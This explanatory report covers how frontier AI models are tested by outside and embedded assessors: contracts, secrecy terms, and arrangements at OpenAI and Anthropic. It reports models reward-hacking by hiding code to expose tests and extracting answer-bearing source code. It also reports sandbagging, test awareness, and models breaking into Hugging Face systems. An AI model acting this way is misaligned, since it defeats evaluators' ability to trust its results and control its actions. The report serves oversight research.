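In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by xAI, gave users a button for editing pictures on the site with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users soon asked Grok in public replies to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

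The legal limits on testing don't explain this failure, because in most countries xAI's staff could have uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress them. Even if Grok had complied with only half of these requests, five attempts would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Either xAI did not run this test, or it released the feature despite the result. The misuse was easy to foresee, since journalists had shown in August 2025 that Grok's video tool would make topless videos of Taylor Swift. xAI's numerical condition for release, that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, applied to biology and chemistry and would not have prevented this feature's release.

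On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but did not change what the tool could do. Five days later the company announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

Reuters reporters then ran roughly the test that xAI could have run. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. The samples were small and the reporters chose the requests, but Grok's responses are strong evidence that the repair was incomplete, and that xAI had not tested it well or had accepted the result.

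Governments reacted faster than they usually do to a failed safeguard. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. On 26 January the European Commission began formal proceedings, partly to determine whether X had properly assessed the risks before it added Grok's features in the EU. Developers may therefore be held responsible for skipping a test before launch, as well as for the images their models produce.

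Since 29 June, it has been an offence in Britain under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The accused has a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. A developer would find that hard to prove without records of its tests.

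### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU's ban on such systems has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Its terms, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibit selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate CSAM. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

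The ban affects general image generators as well as apps built for undressing people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, like safe prompt design or abuse detection. The standard for an adequate safeguard is still unsettled, and the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

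If the guidelines set a maximum failure rate, developers could measure their own rate for adult images with consenting volunteers, much as the Reuters reporters did. For CSAM, they could report only indirect estimates unless national law lets them or someone else test directly. The ban's wording leaves some doubt about whether it applies to the pictures that caused the scandal, because many showed women in bikinis, which cover what it calls "intimate parts".

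## Outside testing firms and how an engagement runs

The reporters who tested Grok needed only an account and some photographs, but outsiders can test a leading model before its release only if the developer provides it, usually with conditions about secrecy and publication. Few organisations do this work regularly. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the groups behind them. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations themselves, and the same few outside testers recurred across different companies' cards.

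### Who the testers are

| Tester | Main subject | Legal form | Payment from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous work, including AI research | Non-profit | Takes no money, but uses models for free |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming (secretly working against the developer) | Public benefit corporation | Asks for the market rate |
| SecureBio | Biology | Non-profit | Offered by OpenAI |
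| Irregular | Hacking | Company | Offered by OpenAI |
| Accenture, Booz Allen, Scale AI | Depends on the client | Companies | Clients pay |

METR grew out of ARC Evals, a team that tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release in 2023, partly to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. METR gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors. AISI has also contributed, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands.

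Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that handles a project's money and legal affairs. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay fair market value and does not accept other grants or investments from organisations it tests or expects to test.

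SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI has used as outside evidence about its models' knowledge of viruses. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tested how well OpenAI's o3 could evade detection, attack simulated networks and exploit software flaws. It also contributed hacking tests to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5.

Large contractors can supply far more staff than these specialists. Anthropic now works with the consulting firm Accenture, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations do not measure how often models write insecure software or how much their responses to prompts vary. Syphard has a commercial interest in saying so, but customers do need to know both.

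### The contract and its secrecy terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. Some run their own tests on a model. Others review OpenAI's methods. They did this for the worst-case study of gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major laboratories could have repeated the training, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. The third group are specialists who try a model on problems from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice.

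Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive confidential information. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes its unreleased models, all their outputs, whatever the tester discovers by using the models, and the terms of the contract. The tester may use the work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first send the text to OpenAI for written approval.

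The contract counts a model as "non-public" if the public does not have that version on the day the tester wants to publish. After a launch, a tester can therefore repeat its tests on the public model and publish freely. But the public never gets the helpful-only version or the early checkpoints, so results from testing these stay confidential, even though they may be the most informative about danger. Another excerpt ends most secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. That is a long time in this field, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months.

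Testers also have information to protect, mainly their private test questions. OpenAI offers not to store the questions and answers if the tester asks and if this is technically feasible, but sometimes it isn't feasible for a new model.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. Apollo Research has the same rule for the payments it accepts.

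The developer also has to trust the tester's security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two near-misses. In March attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. These incidents give developers a fair reason to demand good security, but a small organisation will find it harder to pay for.

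### Which version the tester gets

The developer next chooses a checkpoint. For o3, OpenAI gave testers both early checkpoints, which left more time to act on the findings, and the final candidates, which were closer to what the public would get. Providing both is better than providing either alone, as long as testers have time to repeat the important tests. The public version may also come to differ from the tested one after launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers often update their systems without giving outsiders new access.

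A tester's level of access determines what they can find out. The public interface is enough to test the finished product's guardrails, but measuring dangerous capabilities requires a helpful-only version. Testers looking for deception need to read the model's reasoning, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose. If outsiders could fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity, they could run the kinds of tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and Anthropic ran on its Claude models.

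In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI reported that the deepest access it had given anyone for o3 was to a helpful-only or base model. It had not let testers fine-tune o3 or examine its internal activity. It let them send more requests than ordinary customers but still capped the number. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have also been able to read the models' reasoning.

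When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning, a version without guardrails, instructions for setting up a suitable harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is far more than a customer gets, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluations have given testers no access to developers' live internal systems, so they could not check how well a company monitors its own use of a model.

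### How METR measured GPT-5.4

METR is best known for estimating models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A model with a six-hour horizon may finish a six-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its testing procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then tries the new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The real test uses a separate set of more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and security, and the model attempts each one six times. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks and some tasks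 need repair, so the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR then looks for cheating. Programs and people pick out suspicious runs, and several reviewers check them before METR settles the scores. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A simple way to write such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

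On this scale, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Reviewers can halve the estimate by rejecting fairly few runs. If b is 1, a model with a 13-hour horizon would succeed on 45% of 16-hour tasks and 93% of one-hour tasks, while a model with a 6-hour horizon would succeed on 27% and 86%. The difference is about 18 runs in 100 on the long tasks and 7 in 100 on the short ones. The estimate for a strong model therefore depends heavily on a small number of long tasks and on how reviewers judge them. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

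The problem got worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates in its summary of the evaluation.

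| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

All three treatments have serious problems. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it gives the model credit for work the model did not do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

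METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI supplied. I think that is reasonable as a forecast, but it is less independent than a result from METR's own tests would have been.

METR also treated the cheating as evidence about the model's character. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches and reports clumsy concealment would probably also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sensible, but it means that this kind of test can't settle the question, whether the result is good or bad. METR acknowledges that answering it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

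### How Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had a reason to. It gave the model questions in a context that made clear that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. As a control, Apollo also had the model answer questions without that incentive.

GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a third test of strategic deception. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, published by Apollo Research in 2025, reported that an earlier model, GPT-5, had sandbagged in such a situation. So tests of this kind can reveal sandbagging, and GPT-5.5's result is a real change from the earlier model's.

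The model's reasoning made the result harder to interpret. In the strategic deception test, 52% of the samples with the incentive, and none of the control samples, contained moderate or stronger signs that the model knew someone was testing its alignment. In some samples, the model identified the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had no inclination to sandbag, or because it realised what the testers were looking for.

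The results are somewhat reassuring for the other 48% of samples, which showed no clear signs of awareness. The model gave wrong answers in only 0.4% of all samples, so even if every error fell in this group, it would have answered over 99% of the group correctly. However, the model may have suspected a test in some of these samples without writing it down.

The zero in the control group suggests that the warning about high scores alerted the model. Testers could make the warning less conspicuous, for example by placing it in a long document that the model has to read anyway. But a model that overlooks the warning has no reason to sandbag, so hiding the warning may also weaken the test.

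Apollo found awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, according to the trade publication Forkast. These figures use a different measure from the 52%. The drop could mean that Sol noticed fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often. Apollo said in a summary on its *Scheming research* page that it found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

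### Early findings, the developer's review and publication

Testers usually share their findings with the developer before anyone else sees them, so that the developer can correct factual errors and repair the model. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. The principles include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers have long given software makers such a period, often 90 days. Without a fixed deadline, a developer could delay an unwelcome report indefinitely.

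The findings can appear in the developer's system card, in a separate report by the tester, or both. OpenAI decides the final text of its system cards, but it shows testers any summary of their work before publishing it. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish a separate report based on confidential access. OpenAI says it reviews these reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

METR's report on Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the same notice. According to METR, both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check the Sol report only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted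 as robust formal oversight".

An informal understanding is probably enough while relations are good, but it might not hold if METR concluded, based on evidence from confidential access, that a model was too dangerous to release. A better contract would let the developer remove specific secrets but not the tester's overall conclusion about risk.

### Whether developers act on the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to find out whether outside testing changes anything. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models, including 211 adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

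Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

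The 86% can include findings that companies did not ignore, since a developer may fix a problem without announcing it or may already have planned the same fix. Confidentiality makes such cases more likely, because a tester who reports a flaw privately may never be able to publish it. Even if developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179, or 43%, would still lack a proper response.

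The study compares AI testing with oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. OpenAI's handling of the gpt-oss review is a modest example of what a developer could do voluntarily. If companies published each outside recommendation and what they did about it, a study like this one could measure their responses instead of their announcements.

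### How independent the testers are

Payment is the most familiar concern. Apollo Research argues that testers should be paid fairly for their work, as in established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset its client. Financial auditors have the same problem, but a company that dismisses its auditor usually has to hire another. Similar rules are only starting to reach AI.

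Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, says it has not accepted payment from leading laboratories for running evaluations. Gyges objects that METR accepts free tokens, which are the laboratories' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. This link is indirect and seems a fairly weak reason to expect bias. The tokens are a stronger reason, because METR needs them for its research and a developer could stop supplying them.

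METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

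Companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judging models. Barnes likewise says that METR needs people who might otherwise work at a laboratory, because companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. This is a good reason to hire such people, but not to let them assess their friends' work. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A similar rule for close personal relationships would be harder to apply in an organisation of 35 people, but probably still worthwhile.

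Critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Some attack METR for its links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophe from AI. Those links might make METR too ready to find danger, while friendships with laboratory staff might make it too lenient. METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up research, which is some evidence against leniency, but outsiders cannot see which findings METR left out or softened.

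Dependence on access is harder to solve because it affects paid and unpaid testers alike. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but any tester of an unreleased model depends on the developer to provide it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate", and the members decide when it is appropriate.

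Testers have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, which cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when a tester should withdraw. If the main testers all refused work below that standard, a developer could not pick the most accommodating one, but it could still forgo outside testing. Zhipu AI and xAI answered the same 2025 survey as OpenAI. One had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the other said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but would not name them.

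## Assessors placed inside the laboratories in late 2026

Unlike most outside testers, an embedded assessor works temporarily inside the developer's offices and systems, and can examine things like training records and monitoring as well as the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such arrangements in September 2026, and by mid-November they had made agreements with outside organisations. OpenAI's agreements give much less access than its chief executive had promised, so what the public learns from them will depend heavily on the terms.

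### Why Apollo Research wants assessors inside

In late September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face during a hacking test. It also argued that some of the most severe harm could happen while only the developer's staff are using a model, often long before release. For example, a model working against its developer might start running inside the company without oversight, or tamper with the training of its successor.

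Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, someone who tested only the model could not have learned how long OpenAI's staff took to stop the agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September.

Apollo's remaining argument is that evaluation awareness weakens tests of a finished model. An assessor inside the company can read records of the model's work outside tests and may be able to examine its internal activity. This is only a partial remedy, because the assessor's own tests are as easy to recognise as anyone else's, and a model may suspect a test even during real work.

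Apollo wants to do this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its argument about timing is hard to dispute, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the July incident.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, adds a practical reason for placing assessors on site. Deep remote access exposes sensitive systems over the internet, where an attacker could steal the assessor's credentials. A developer can instead have the assessor work in its offices, on a company computer in a supervised room. Similarly, the European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office at the bank and can read its systems but not change them.

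### From short pilots to signed agreements

METR did the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

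Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on 12 September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used an essay to promise this access. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

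Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to give assessors the same access as their highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. It also asks them to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let assessors publish their findings and the terms they worked under. Finally, the letter calls for protection against retaliation, such as lawsuits or the loss of funding after an unflattering report.

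OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release. They would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. They would also test the safeguards against misuse, with partial access to how those safeguards work. Ordinary outside testers could answer few of these questions.

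The agreements came on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

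### What each organisation is assessing at OpenAI

| Assessor | Main question | Material from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect bad behaviour? | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents |
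| METR | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training? | Access for interpretability researchers to study the model's internal workings |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, roughly 35 times as much as METR's first pilot at Anthropic.

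The assessors will evaluate the four claims in Apollo's outline of a safety case as they apply to subversion. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. Apollo plans to publish one report on whether training rewarded subversion, and another on tests, internal use and whether people could detect subversive reasoning.

A narrow investigation can disprove such claims more easily than it can support them. One clear attempt at subversion in the internal records would disprove the claim that models never attempted it during internal use. To support the claim, Apollo would have to know that the records covered all internal use and that its search would have found any attempt. So the limits on what Apollo may see matter most if it finds nothing wrong.

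Transluce has a shorter and more specific task. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks to assess whether the evaluations OpenAI runs after post-training are good at finding deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is useful because OpenAI relies on those evaluations for many decisions, and a model can score well because a test is weak. Transluce may also run its own tests for comparison. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

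METR's assessment covers only one training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can run new experiments on the saved checkpoints. This makes the assessment much less dependent on OpenAI's idea of what might be wrong. A thorough study of the largest run could also reveal problems that appear only at that scale, though it would be weaker evidence about how OpenAI trains its other models.

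Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to debug and improve models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent assurance.

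### The terms that decide what the public learns

An assessor may be unable to publish an important finding. Under all the terms Apollo and Transluce have described, OpenAI sees a report before it is published and may ask for changes to protect confidential information.

Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". That could cover a lot, since most of what an embedded assessor sees is non-public. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' privacy.

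A more serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a model like the one in the July incident, it could not tell the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management would know. But there would be no public pressure on the committee to act.

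Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team turned off a safety check for part of a training run. If Apollo finds the change in the training records, Apollo can report the change. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, which OpenAI can decline to give.

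There is a reasonable case for checking such remarks, because employees can misremember or may know only some of the facts. But attestation lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether the remark was wrong, confidential or merely embarrassing.

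Publication can also take a long time. OpenAI's principles allow time for repairs first, which is sensible if early publication would help an attacker, but there is much less reason to wait when the problem is in the company's procedures. Apollo's four months will last until at least mid-March 2027, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the models in question. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

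OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict where assessors can work afterwards. A cooling-off period can stop assessors from taking what they learned at one laboratory straight to a competitor, and can reduce the temptation to go easy on a company that might soon offer them a job. In the United States, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would be a greater burden in AI safety because the field is small.

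The most useful protection may be the assessor's right to describe its own limits, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to sensible requests, because any refusal will appear in the report. Because OpenAI can decline requests, a report without findings doesn't prove that there are no problems. However, an assessor can report only the limits it knows about, and it may never learn that a relevant dataset exists.

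### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

The critics' strongest evidence comes from the assessors. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced the pilot. Transluce presumably accepted weaker terms because it thought a limited assessment was better than none and could lead to a fuller one.

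Apollo has also complained about the scope of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could still find a serious problem but could hardly conclude that training in general did not reward subversion. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

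In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out an assessor's blind spots.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that employees may tell an on-site assessor about concerns they have not raised with management, but they are much less likely to do so if management has to know about the conversation first.

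OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to key safety claims.

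The company has good reasons to be cautious. An assessor inside the building may overhear research plans or learn how engineers solve problems, and the company can't control this as easily as access to a document. The assessor's records may also become evidence in a lawsuit. An American court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Because embedding is voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on risks that a rival can avoid by refusing.

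But these reasons were just as true when Altman made the pledge. They justify some restrictions, such as keeping assessors away from unrelated projects, but they do not make the current access employee-like. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to, but concludes that they do not meet the pledge, which seems right. It now matters more whether the second round gives assessors what they were refused in the first.

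### Anthropic and METR's access to its research data

Anthropic was quicker to name its partners. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's pledge, announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would lead work on red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That could relieve the shortage of qualified assessors, but Accenture also sells AI deployment services, so it has a commercial reason to want businesses to trust the models.

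On 15 October Anthropic said that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and had begun early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors. An outside organisation can examine that information and publish a reasoned conclusion.

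An early example is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later. An outsider with only benchmark scores could not have checked the estimated doubling against Anthropic's internal evidence. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for new regulation.

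In the published version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot judge for themselves whether the evidence supports a speed-up of 1.5 times or 3 times.

The speed of research is probably harder to report on than most subjects, because competitors would want to copy the details that show why it is increasing. A report on deceptive behaviour might need fewer cuts. It is encouraging that Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion.

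Anthropic currently decides what to do with METR's findings, and METR's access does not give it the power to stop anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about development.

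### How much assurance each arrangement offers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for comparing audits. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The companies and assessors have not published ratings on this scale, but the terms of each arrangement roughly indicate its level.

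Transluce's pilot fits the first level, since it lasts six weeks and covers selected evaluations. METR's study of one training run at OpenAI also belongs there, although METR's freedom to choose its own experiments makes it a strong example. Apollo's pilot is still at the first level if Meinke's description of its scope is accurate, but it could reach the second if it got broad enough access to compare OpenAI's claims with records from training and internal use. Goodfire's project doesn't fit the scale well, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers rather than verify the company's claims.

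METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closest to the second level or slightly above it. METR has employee-like access, and Anthropic has promised to make the arrangement permanent, so METR should be able to notice when the company changes its practices. It is too early to place the work by Accenture and SecureBio.

None of these arrangements is near the highest level. An assessor who relies on records the company selects could miss something the company is deliberately hiding, however long the assessment lasts. For verification to withstand deception, assessors would need to choose their own samples from complete records and have an independent way of confirming that the records are complete. Unannounced visits, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists as an option, would also make it harder for a company to prepare what an assessor sees.

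## Government testers, testing time and the rules on both

The best-known government testers of AI models, in Britain and the United States, test models by agreement with the developers. They have no legal power comparable to that of bank inspectors, who can demand an office inside a bank. They often get only a week or so to test a model before its release.

### The British and American institutes

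The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, someone who checks whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon has to know which details are secret. AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to a large share of Britain's public computing for AI research.

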